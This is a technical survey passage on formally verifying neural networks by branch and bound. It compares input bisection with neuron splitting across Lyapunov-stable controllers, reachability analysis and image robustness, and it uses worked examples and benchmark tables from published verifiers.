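A neural controller reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs a command, such as a torque. A closed-loop property concerns the controller and the machine together, for example that the pendulum always ends up upright. These problems suit input bisection because the state usually has few dimensions and much of the difficulty comes from physics that has no on and off phases to split on.

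In discrete time, a pendulum's speed v changes in each step of length Δt according to

new v = v + Δt · ((u − b·v)/(m·l²) + (g/l)·sin θ),

where θ is the angle, u the torque from the controller, b the friction, m the mass, l the length and g the gravity. Even if a verifier fixed the state of every ReLU in the controller, the sine would remain, and a linear program could not settle the case exactly. Cutting the range of θ narrows the sine and the controller's neurons together.

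Smooth operations also reward small boxes more than ReLUs do. Li and colleagues bound a sine between tangent and secant lines, and a product xy from below by a plane such as

xy ≥ a·y + b·x − a·b,

where a and b are now the lower limits of x and y. The error is (x − a)(y − b), which is at most the product of the two widths, so halving both widths quarters it. A secant line's error likewise falls with the square of the width. In Scholz's terms these relaxations have order 2, while a ReLU's kink has order 1.

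### The Lyapunov condition on a box

The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. V is zero at the equilibrium, the state where the system should come to rest, and positive everywhere else. Write π for the controller and, in this section, f for the physics, so the next state is x′ = f(x, π(x)). The condition is

V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0 for every x except the equilibrium.

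In practice, verifiers check the stronger requirement V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a fixed κ > 0. After t steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state converges to the equilibrium. With κ = 0.1, V is at most about 0.5% of its starting value after 50 steps. The verifier only has to check one step from each state, not a whole trajectory.

However, a trajectory might leave the box on which the verifier proved the decrease. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore certify only the states in the box with V(x) < ρ, for some number ρ. Their condition requires every state in the box either to have V(x) ≥ ρ, or to have a next state that lies in the box and has a sufficiently lower V. As one function, this is

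F(x) = max(min((1 − κ)V(x) − V(x′), m(x′)), V(x) − ρ) ≥ 0,

where m(x′) is the distance from x′ to the nearest face of the box, counted as negative outside it. If the condition holds, a trajectory that starts in the certified region can never leave it, because V never rises back to ρ.

α,β-CROWN treats the controller, the physics and V as one graph of operations and bounds the parts of F on a box of states. The box passes if the bounds prove V ≥ ρ throughout, or if they prove both the decrease and that the next state stays inside. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box along a state variable and bounds the pieces. Yang and colleagues repeat the whole proof with different values of ρ to find the largest one that works.

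Earlier methods required V to decrease over the entire box, then certified the largest set V < ρ that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with x′ = 0.9x, V = x₁² + x₂² and a square box. The older approach certifies only the inscribed circle, which covers 79% of the square, while theirs certifies the whole square. The difference matters more for a quadrotor modeled in a vertical plane, where a gradient search always found counterexamples to the older condition during training, so there was nothing to verify.

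### The equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V(x) and V(x′) are both zero, so the slack is zero too and bisection alone may never finish. For example, with one state variable, x′ = 0.9x, V = x² and κ = 0.1, the slack is 0.9x² − 0.81x² = 0.09x². On an interval [a, b] with a > 0, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.9a² − 0.81b², which is positive only if b is less than about 1.054a. Covering [0.01, 1] therefore takes at least 88 intervals, and every further factor of ten toward zero takes about 44 more, so no finite number of intervals reaches zero.

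One remedy is to allow a small tolerance. A code example by Li and colleagues uses κ = 0.1 and lets V(x′) exceed (1 − κ)V(x) by up to 10⁻⁶. The proof then shows only that V falls to about 10⁻⁶/κ = 10⁻⁵, not that the state reaches the equilibrium. For continuous time, Li and colleagues exclude the states with V below some small c₁ and prove that every trajectory enters this inner region in finite time and stays there.

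Yang and colleagues also changed α,β-CROWN's rule for choosing cuts to give priority to cuts through the equilibrium. This can help when V contains absolute values, as some of theirs do. Suppose V = |x|, x′ = 0.9x and κ = 0.05, so the slack is 0.05|x|. On a box with zero inside, the linear upper bound on |x′| is above zero at x = 0, and the proof fails. If zero is an endpoint, V is linear on the box, so the linear bound is exact. Its minimum is zero, which satisfies F ≥ 0.

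Excluding a region is easy to get wrong. DITL, Wu and colleagues' 2023 tool based on mixed-integer programming, was meant to skip only states in which every variable is within 0.1 of zero. Yang and colleagues found that for PVTOL, a vertical-takeoff aircraft with six state variables, the code skipped a state if *any* variable was that close. In a box reaching from −1 to 1 in each variable, this excludes 47% of the volume instead of the intended millionth. After Wu and colleagues fixed the code, their training no longer succeeded on this system.

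### Barrier functions and other certificates

A barrier function h proves safety instead of convergence. The safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0, and in continuous time the condition is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

where f now gives the state's rate of change and α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes along the trajectory. Near the edge of the safe set, h is almost zero, so it can hardly fall any further, and the trajectory cannot cross the edge. To get a problem on a box, Li and colleagues require every state to satisfy either this inequality or h(x) < 0. α,β-CROWN computes the gradient ∇h as additional operations in the graph and relaxes them like any others.

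Verifying some properties requires a box with more dimensions than the system has. To prove contraction, meaning that nearby trajectories approach each other, Li and colleagues vary both the state and the offset to a second state, which doubles the number of dimensions. Each unknown disturbance, such as wind, adds another dimension.

### Comparisons with MILP and SMT tools

Yang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on controllers that DITL had trained, so both tools checked the same networks.

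| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN (seconds) | DITL (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 129 | 448 |
| PVTOL | 6 | 217 | 1,935 |

Startup accounts for most of α,β-CROWN's time on the pendulum. On PVTOL, both tools used the same region, which was mistakenly too small, to keep the comparison fair. α,β-CROWN's advantage grows with the number of state variables, but it also runs on a graphics processor and uses a bounding method built for networks, so the kind of split explains at most part of that advantage.

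The comparison with SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas containing arithmetic, is weaker. Yang and colleagues compare certified regions instead of times. On the pendulum and path tracking, their region contains the one certified by NLC, a method that uses an SMT solver. But NLC's developers had searched a smaller area, and each method trained its own controller. Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as much more scalable than the SMT solver dReal, but report no times.

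### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Yang and colleagues train the controller and V together on counterexamples from a gradient search and run the verifier only at the end. This removes violations but does nothing to make the verifier's bounds tight. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the bounds themselves, which is possible because they are differentiable in the network's weights. Their method, CT-BaB, works as follows:

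1. Divide the box of states into a coarse grid of smaller boxes.
2. Compute a bound on the worst violation in each box, and adjust the weights to reduce these bounds.
3. After each pass through the data, bisect every box that still fails. Try each dimension and choose the one that gives the lowest total loss on the two halves.
4. When training ends, pass the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which cuts the remaining failures further.

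The training loss also penalizes the certified region if it becomes too small. Without this penalty, the network could satisfy the condition by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere.

The table compares final verification times. CT-BaB's verification starts from the training boxes, which reduces its times. The last column is the certified region's share of the original box, calculated from the published volumes.

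| System | Dimensions | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Boxes in final verification | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 12 | 88% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 60,079 | 58% |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 134,187 | 52% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 17,940 | 8% |
| PVTOL | 6 | – | 16 s | 40,603,447 | 0.9% |
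| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 154,390,951 | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 2,745,392,253 | 0.1% |

In the "angle only" and "lidar only" rows, the controller receives sensor readings instead of the full state, and a second network estimates the rest. The proof must cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions. The largest case therefore has only four physical state variables.

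Processing 2.7 billion boxes in 0.8 hours works out to about a microsecond per box. At that speed, the 10¹⁰ boxes in the basic count for five inputs at order 1 would take about three hours. Without the head start, verification began from the original box and timed out after 12 hours.

The improvement is smaller when training time is included. On the largest system, training took 2.0 hours with CT-BaB and 7.5 minutes with the counterexample method, but CT-BaB still took less time overall, 2.8 hours against 9.0. On the six-dimensional quadrotor, CT-BaB took longer overall, 1.51 hours against 1.24. Shi and colleagues report an 80-fold speedup in verification for a quadrotor, while Li and colleagues report only a fivefold speedup and don't describe the setup.

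Shi and colleagues also report a certified region with 164 times the volume on the eight-dimensional system. In eight dimensions, this corresponds to a region less than twice as wide in each direction.

The shares in the last column shrink partly because of geometry. A ball that touches every face of a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 1.6% in eight. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) notes that random training points in higher dimensions therefore almost always miss the states that converge. Its method finds useful points by gradient descent and expands the box during training, instead of fixing a large one in advance.

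### Reachability over many steps

Unlike a Lyapunov proof, reachability analysis doesn't need a suitable V. It bounds the states the system can be in after one step, then repeats this for each later step, using the previous bound as the starting set. The simplest version encloses the states in a box at each step, and the errors accumulate.

Suppose the system rotates the state by 45 degrees per step, and the starting set is a square of width 2. The smallest upright box around a rotated square is √2 times as wide, so the box has width 4 after two steps and 64 after ten, although the true set is the original square both times. This growth is called the wrapping error. It occurs even though the system is linear and each step's box is as small as possible.

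Partitioning the starting set reduces the error. With k cells per side, each cell's box starts with width 2/k and still doubles in width every two steps. The union of the boxes has width 2 + 2/k after two steps and 2 + 62/k after ten. Reducing that width to 2.5 takes 16 cells for two steps and 15,376 for ten. Partitioning is therefore much less effective over longer horizons, even with only two state variables.

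Everett and colleagues made the partition adaptive. Their method simulates many trajectories, then repeatedly cuts the cell whose bounds extend furthest beyond the simulated states. A cell whose bounds lie inside the simulated range needs no further cuts, because it cannot widen the final result. The simulations only determine where to cut, so a poor sample wastes time but cannot invalidate the proof.

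The verifier can instead carry linear expressions in the starting state through all the steps and convert them to numeric bounds only at the end. For the rotation, this is exact without any cuts. For nonlinear systems, the verifier still needs a range at each step to build its relaxations, so wide intermediate boxes still loosen the result.

### Cutting the state at later steps

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues combine these ideas in a verifier called CLIPPER. It checks that every trajectory reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. CLIPPER copies the controller and the physics once for each step and joins the copies into a single graph, so that it can propagate linear bounds through all the steps.

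To relax a term such as speed times the cosine of the heading, CLIPPER starts from a grid with a lower and an upper value at each point. Surfaces interpolated between these values enclose the term. CLIPPER then chooses a slope for a plane and lowers the plane until it is at or below the lower value at every grid point. This puts the plane at or below the whole lower surface, because each point on that surface is a weighted average of grid values. CLIPPER constructs an upper plane the same way from the upper values. Any slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes to tighten the bound.

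Each subproblem consists of four parts:

- a box of starting states and disturbances
- limits on single state variables at later steps
- relaxations of the physics on the ranges that these limits allow
- a range for the value entering each neuron that CLIPPER has split

CLIPPER can split a neuron or cut a state variable at any step. A cut at step 0 is ordinary input bisection. A cut at step 15 separates the trajectories by, for example, their heading at that step, which immediately narrows the range of every term that uses the heading. But CLIPPER then has to recompute the later ranges for each half, and the halves overlap unless the cut falls on a grid line. CLIPPER chooses the candidate with the largest gradient, which measures how strongly the final bound depends on it.

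Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural control systems. The table gives times in seconds for eight of them, and a dash means the tool failed or did not support the problem.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
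| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, CORA 8 and immrax 7. OvertPoly, which encodes the whole system as a mixed-integer program, solved 4. CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the set of states turns with the vehicle's heading. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to wrapping error, since CLIPPER reports boxes while CORA uses shapes that can rotate. All these results are for discrete-time versions of the systems, and a proof for such a version does not automatically cover the continuous motion.

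CLIPPER never selected a neuron split on any of these problems. On the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass, and most of the error came from the physics. This is direct evidence that splitting states suits such systems, but it isn't a full comparison, because CLIPPER ranks splits by gradient and doesn't measure what a neuron split would have achieved.

Akinwande and colleagues also compared cuts at any step with cuts at step 0 only, which is plain input bisection, using 96 subproblems each time. Allowing later cuts reduced the final set's volume by a factor of 1.4 on the unicycle and 1.7 on attitude control, but reduced its width per dimension by only 8% to 9%. The runs also took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. Plain input bisection could have made more cuts in that time, so its disadvantage may be smaller than the difference in volume.

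### The largest systems so far

The largest systems in these experiments are an airplane and a quadrotor, each with 12 state variables. The airplane's safety property is false, and CLIPPER only computed a set that contains the airplane's reachable states, which is not a proof of safety. Six of the airplane's variables start at fixed values, so its starting box varies in only six dimensions. Every tool failed on the quadrotor, which runs for 50 steps instead of 20. The largest systems CLIPPER certified have six state variables. For Lyapunov conditions, the largest proof covers eight dimensions.

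The number of boxes is the main limit. In CT-BaB's final verification, the count rose from 154 million in six dimensions to 2.7 billion in eight, although the eight-dimensional region being split was far smaller. Shi and colleagues warn that if a system has too many dimensions, verification may fail no matter how long training runs.

### Splitting the physics

GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) present in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, can split on sines and products, which the case for bisection had assumed was impossible. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN. It splits the range of values entering a nonlinear operation in two and treats each part as a separate case, with a tighter relaxation of that operation. Since a sine has no natural switching point like a ReLU's zero, GenBaB computes good cutting points in advance and stores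 them in a table. It uses the linear bounds to estimate which operation is most worth splitting.

Li and colleagues write that such splits can complete a proof without splitting the input. These splits could help most when a system has many state variables but a few nonlinear operations cause most of the error. The GenBaB paper applies its method to AC optimal power flow, a problem in running electricity grids.

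For small systems, the two kinds of split can be the same. The pendulum's only sine is applied directly to the angle, so splitting the sine's range is the same as cutting that input. In the quadrotor, the sine of the tilt is multiplied by the total thrust, which comes from the controller. Splitting on the thrust differs from cutting an input because many different states can produce the same thrust. The split tightens the product directly, but the verifier has to use the new constraint to narrow anything else, as it does with a neuron split.

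None of these papers compares GenBaB with input bisection on the same controllers. Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both split the input in their Lyapunov proofs, but their systems have at most eight dimensions. For larger systems, Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on values inside the network during training as well.

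## Why bisection fails on images perturbed pixel by pixel

The largest Lyapunov proofs covered eight dimensions. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The usual robustness property lets every pixel vary independently by up to ε, so the input box has 784 dimensions. Bisection rarely finishes on such a box unless the first bounds already come close to a proof.

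### One cut among 784 pixels

Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Branch and bound would never build this full grid, but a more immediate problem is that halving one pixel's range barely tightens the bounds on the network's output.

Suppose all 784 pixels of an image contribute equally to the width of a linear bound's range on the output. Cutting one pixel's range in half then removes about 0.064% of that width. With only five inputs that contribute equally, one cut removes 10%. To remove 10% on the image, a verifier has to cut 157 different pixels along every branch of the tree, which makes about 2 × 10⁴⁷ boxes.

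Even this small gain goes to only one of the two halves. In the half that contains the worst corner, the bound improves only because the relaxations of the hidden neurons tighten, and they tighten just as slowly. For a first-layer neuron that gives every pixel a weight of the same size and receives values from −r to r, Neurify's relaxation is off by at most r/2. One cut narrows the neuron's range by 0.064% and reduces the maximum error by about the same percentage.

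Choosing which pixel to cut also takes a lot of computation. BaBSB would need to compute 784 pairs of bounds each time to try every cut. If the pixels are equal, this computation doesn't help, because every cut is equally poor.

### What one neuron split removes

Splitting the same neuron removes its entire relaxation error in both cases. Halving all 784 pixels could still leave half of the error.

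If k unstable neurons contribute equally to the error of the bound, splitting one removes 1/k of it. Bisecting one of n inputs that contribute equally removes about 1/(2n). Splitting a neuron therefore removes more error when k is below 2n, which is 1,568 for a digit image but only 10 for a network with five inputs. This comparison is rough, because real neurons and pixels contribute unequally and errors compound from layer to layer. But it explains why the same verifier might work better with input splits on ACAS Xu and neuron splits on images.

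The verifier still has to find an influential neuron. BaBSR, the verifier that Bunel and colleagues designed for larger networks, gets a score for every unstable neuron from one backward pass, however many there are. For each neuron, the pass returns a number ν, which measures how strongly an increase in the neuron's output would lower f. The relaxation then lowers the bound by

e = −ul/(u − l) · max(ν, 0),

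and a split removes this term. A split also replaces the relaxation's slope, a = u/(u − l), with 0 or 1. If b is the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum, the new slope changes the bound by aνb in the inactive case and by (a − 1)νb in the active case. BaBSR adds the lower of these two changes to e and takes the absolute value:

s = |e + min(aνb, (a − 1)νb)|.

If a neuron has limits −4 and 4, ν = ½ and b = 1, then e is 1 and the two changes are ¼ and −¼, so the score is ¾. The score ignores the split's effect on earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues found that this effect is generally smaller when the weights within each layer have similar sizes. They also found that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer, where each neuron sees only a few pixels, often achieve little. BaBSR doesn't split neurons in that layer until the scores elsewhere are small.

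### ReluVal and Neurify on digit images

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. It proved 956 of 1,000 images safe at ε = 1 and 721 at ε = 2, presumably on the usual scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. As ε grew further, more runs timed out and the share of images proved safe fell quickly toward zero.

The better-sounding figure in the introduction of the ReluVal paper, 39.4%, is probably an average over five perturbation sizes. It is presented there as the share of 5,000 images verified for perturbations up to 5, but the experiment tested 1,000 images at each of five values of ε, which also makes 5,000 tests. If 39.4% is the average, ReluVal completed 1,970 proofs, and only 293 of them came from the 3,000 tests at ε = 3, 4 and 5.

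The later Neurify paper separates the effect of the bounds from that of the split. Wang and colleagues compared the original ReluVal, ReluVal with Neurify's symbolic linear relaxation, and Neurify itself on 100 random images, with ε from 1 to 10 and a limit of 600 seconds. The three networks they used had 48, 100 and 1,024 hidden neurons. These are all below the threshold of 1,568, so the rough rule favors activation splitting even if every neuron is unstable.

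The better relaxation helped bisection settle 15% more cases on average, but it still usually timed out when ε was large and did not match Neurify, which settled up to 65% more cases than the original ReluVal. The 65% includes the benefit of the relaxation, but subtracting the 15% would not isolate the effect of the split, because one figure is a maximum and the other an average. Neurify also passes each case to a linear programming solver, which can use all the relaxed constraints together, so the solver may account for part of its lead.

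Wang and colleagues tried to verify a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs on 100 images. They counted the timeouts with the relaxation alone and with neuron splits added.

| ε | Timeouts, relaxation alone | Timeouts, with neuron splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

At ε = 1, every image was settled without splitting. Bisection may therefore have contributed little to ReluVal's 956 proofs at the same ε, although ReluVal's bounds are looser and it was tested on a different network. Neuron splits helped a lot at ε = 5 but settled only 10 images at ε = 10. The timeouts fall again at larger ε, probably because counterexamples become common and easy to find. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar pattern on their other digit networks.

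Splitting on neurons also often failed on DAVE, a network with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs that steers a car from camera images. Neurify had an hour per image to prove that the steering angle would change by less than 30 degrees. It succeeded on 5 of 10 images at ε = 1, one at ε = 2 and none at ε = 5.

### Robust digit classifiers

Bunel and colleagues used two networks. One had the same layer sizes as Neurify's convolutional network and was trained by Wong and Kolter's method to resist small perturbations. The other was a reduced version with 1,226 ReLUs. They chose values of ε from 0.11 to 0.175 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. On the 0–255 scale that is 28 to 45, more than any value in the table above.

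Each verifier first ran for 100 seconds on the easy properties, meaning those that MIPplanet could solve in that time. MIPplanet gives the problem to a mixed-integer solver. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, does the same in its complete mode.

| Verifier | Splits on | Result on the easy properties |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | neuron | better than MIPplanet |
| ERAN | neuron, through the solver | similar to MIPplanet |
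| BaBSB | input | solved some, but far fewer than MIPplanet |
| Planet, reluBaB, Reluplex, Neurify | neuron | solved none |

BaBSB, which bisects 784 pixels, beat four verifiers that split on activations. Bunel and colleagues do not explain this partial success, which is odd because they describe BaBSB as solving linear programs to refine its intermediate bounds, in addition to trying every cut.

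The four failures are easier to understand. Planet has no rule for choosing a neuron, and Bunel and colleagues consider the rules in Reluplex and Neurify much less effective than BaBSR's. Neurify also ran on one processor core here, compared with eight in its own tests, and was tested on larger perturbations. reluBaB has the tightest bounds of the four but recomputes all of them for every subproblem. On the reduced network, each subproblem can require 2,452 linear programs, which would take almost seven minutes at 0.17 seconds each, though the programs for early layers are smaller. reluBaB may not have finished one subproblem before the time limit.

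After a split, BaBSR sets one of the chosen neuron's bounds to zero, updates the other intermediate bounds with fast formulas and solves a single linear program for the output. Its bounds are looser, so it needs more subproblems, but it can process them much faster.

BaBSR did best overall on the full set of properties with a one-hour limit. It clearly beat MIPplanet on the larger network. On the reduced network, its lead shrank as the properties got harder, and MIPplanet narrowly won on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. This would fit the difference between the networks, because a verifier can solve about 21,000 linear programs in an hour on the reduced network but fewer than 720 on the larger one. Activation splitting therefore did well on these images only when the verifier chose its neurons carefully and computed its bounds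 quickly.

### Dimension is only part of the explanation

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) chooses ReLU splits over input splits because they work better on high-dimensional inputs. In practice, how much progress each split makes matters more than the worst-case number of cases. The usual argument against input splitting is that the number of boxes grows exponentially, but the number of activation patterns does too. By the count in *Learning to Split*, 4,804 neurons have up to 2⁴⁸⁰⁴ patterns, or about 10¹⁴⁴⁶, so activation splitting would look even worse than halving every pixel if judged by worst-case counts alone.

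Another reason, according to Bunel and colleagues, is that the inputs are only a small fraction of the places where a verifier could split in a large network. But more options help only if some of them are better, and their own results show that a verifier can do badly even with thousands of neurons to choose from.

A box with 784 dimensions can also be easy to verify if ε is small, because few neurons are then unstable. If a first-layer neuron receives z at the original image, its input ranges over z ± ε·S, where S is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so the neuron is unstable only if z is within ε·S of zero. Halving ε roughly halves the number of unstable neurons in this layer, if the values of z are spread evenly near zero, and also halves the typical error of each. The layer's total error therefore falls to about a quarter, while the true change in the output falls only to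 about half. This is why a linear relaxation can verify many images at small ε without any split.

Some pixels may also barely matter. If 20 pixels account for 90% of the width of a linear bound, cutting one of them removes 2.25% of the width on average, about 35 times as much as in the equal case. ReluVal's monotonicity test can also rule out pixels. If 780 pass, only four are left to cut. But the test needs tight bounds on the derivatives, which are hard to get when many neurons are unstable, so it is least likely to help on the hardest images.

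Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only part of the image, but this helps bisection only if most of the error comes from a few neurons that depend on the same pixels. In the networks that Bunel and colleagues tested, a first-layer neuron takes input from 16 pixels, so bisecting one pixel's interval narrows the neuron's range by about 3% if the weights are equal in size. Away from the edges, each pixel affects only 4 of the 196 neurons that share a filter, so the average narrowing across all 196 is 0.064%, the same as before.

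Having few inputs does not guarantee success either, as the TwinStream networks showed. Problems with the same number of inputs can also differ greatly in difficulty. Three digit networks each have 784 inputs, but with an hour per property, Neurify timed out on none of 500 properties for the network with 48 neurons, on 35 for the one with 100, and on 137 for the one with 1,024.

The number of inputs can be misleading. Neurify settled 479 of 500 properties on a malware classifier with 545,334 inputs and 100 ReLUs. In these properties, an attacker can only add permissions to an app, so most of the inputs stay fixed.

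### Image benchmarks in 2026

Most verifiers, including PyRAT, now split on neurons when they handle images. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes most modern verifiers as combining bound propagation with case splits on ReLUs.

Much of the research is therefore about which neuron to split and which subproblem to examine next. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) stresses that well-chosen ReLU splits make much more progress than poor ones. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) keeps an existing rule for choosing neurons but changes the order of the subproblems. Its verifier, Oliva, starts with those most likely to contain a counterexample. In tests on 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as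 earlier methods on MNIST and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images with 3,072 input values each. The speedup was greatest for false properties.

The competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, whose networks take 3,072 and 9,408 inputs, deliberately leave out images that plain CROWN bounds can verify. The remaining true properties need splits or tighter bounds, so the benchmarks overstate how often images typically need them.

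Ladner and colleagues also report Konstantin Kaulen's tests on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved correct and robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
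| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At ε = 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the timeouts, although the number of inputs stayed the same. Timeouts were much rarer at 8/255, even though the boxes are four times as wide in every dimension, probably because training for the larger ε leaves fewer neurons unstable. That training also makes the network much less accurate. TinyImageNet, which has larger images, also had fewer timeouts than CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but it was tested with a smaller ε.

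## Images varied by a few parameters

Suppose an image x can change only by a brightness shift t, added to every pixel, with t between −ε and ε. The possible images x + t·(1, …, 1) form a line segment, so the property has one varied dimension however many pixels there are. Cutting the range of t in half halves the range of every pixel and creates only two subproblems. If 784 pixels varied independently, halving all their ranges would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

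### Making the parameter the input

The verifier can bisect t only if t is an input, so it needs an extra layer in front of the network that computes the image from t. For brightness, this layer connects t to each pixel with a weight of 1 and uses the original pixel values as biases. The combined network has t as its only input.

Without the extra layer, the input to an ordinary verifier would be the box defined by the lowest and highest value of each pixel. This is the same box as for independent pixels, and the segment is one of its diagonals, so the verifier would again have to cut one pixel at a time. The proof may even be impossible, because the box also contains images with some pixels brighter and others darker, which the network may misclassify.

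The box also loosens the bounds before any cut. When t varies by up to ε, the value entering a first-layer neuron changes by at most ε times the absolute value of the sum of its weights. With the box, the limit is ε times the sum of their absolute values. For a neuron with 784 weights of size 1 and random signs, the limit is typically about 28ε without the box and 784ε with it. A verifier that cuts t and then boxes each piece pixel by pixel would need about 28 pieces to get ranges as narrow as those from the uncut segment.

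Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, build such layers for several kinds of change in a tool called Semantify-NN. For a contrast change c and a brightness change b, a pixel with original value x becomes z = (1 + c)x + b, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The clipping equals

max(z, 0) − max(z − 1, 0),

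so one ReLU layer is enough. Shifts in hue also need just one, because red, green and blue are piecewise linear functions of the position on the color wheel.

The table shows the average change that Mohapatra and colleagues could certify on a CIFAR-10 network with layers of 2,048 neurons. They rescale lightness to between 0 and 1.

| Method | Hue | Lightness |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-wise box, same width for all pixels | 0.2° | 0.0004 |
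| Pixel-wise box, separate width for each pixel | 1.7° | 0.001 |
| Extra layer | 21° | 0.047 |
| Extra layer and cuts in the parameter | 58° | 0.244 |
| Smallest change that fooled the network in a grid search | 87° | 0.263 |

The extra layer accounts for most of the gain, but for lightness the cuts improve the result another fivefold and bring it close to the best possible. (The paper lists a 51-fold gain over the second row for hue, but its own bounds give a factor of about 35.)

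### Brightness and contrast on DAVE

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to DAVE, the driving network with 30,000 inputs. They used the same one-hour time limit and 30-degree limit on the steering change as in their tests with independent pixels. The table gives the results for ten images.

| Change | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 10 either way | 10 | 0 | 0 |
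| Brightness, up to 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Brightness, up to 80 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Brightness, up to 90 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Brightness, up to 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast, factor from 0.2 to 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Contrast, factor from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Contrast, factor from 0.99 to 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast, factor from 1 to 1.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast, factor from 1 to 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues write the brightness property as X − ε ≤ X′ ≤ X + ε, which looks the same as the property for independent pixels. They then bisect "the input nodes simultaneously", into one half where X′ lies between X − ε and X and another where it lies between X and X + ε. These halves cover every case only if all pixels brighten or darken together. If the pixels were independent, the split would leave out every image with one pixel brighter and another darker, and the proof would be invalid.

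The results indicate that the two properties differ. At ε = 10, Neurify found a counterexample for each of the ten images when the pixels varied independently, but proved all ten safe for brightness changes.

The formula does not specify whether Neurify bounds each half as a segment or as a pixel-wise box. Both are sound, but boxes are looser. There was only one dimension to split, so the timeouts at larger shifts suggest that the bounds on each piece were loose.

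### Rotation

Rotating an image moves its pixels off the grid, so the program has to interpolate. To find each pixel's new value, it traces the pixel's position back to a point in the original image and averages the four surrounding pixels, giving closer ones more weight. As the angle changes, this point moves along an arc, and the pixel's value follows a curve with kinks where the point passes from one group of four pixels to the next.

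Rotated images form a curve in pixel space rather than a straight segment. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a linear relaxation verifies a set of images in one pass, it also verifies every weighted average of them. Averaging a digit turned 30° left with the same digit turned 30° right overlays the two copies, and the network may well classify the result differently. If it does, no linear relaxation, however tight, can verify the whole range of angles in one pass, so the range must be cut.

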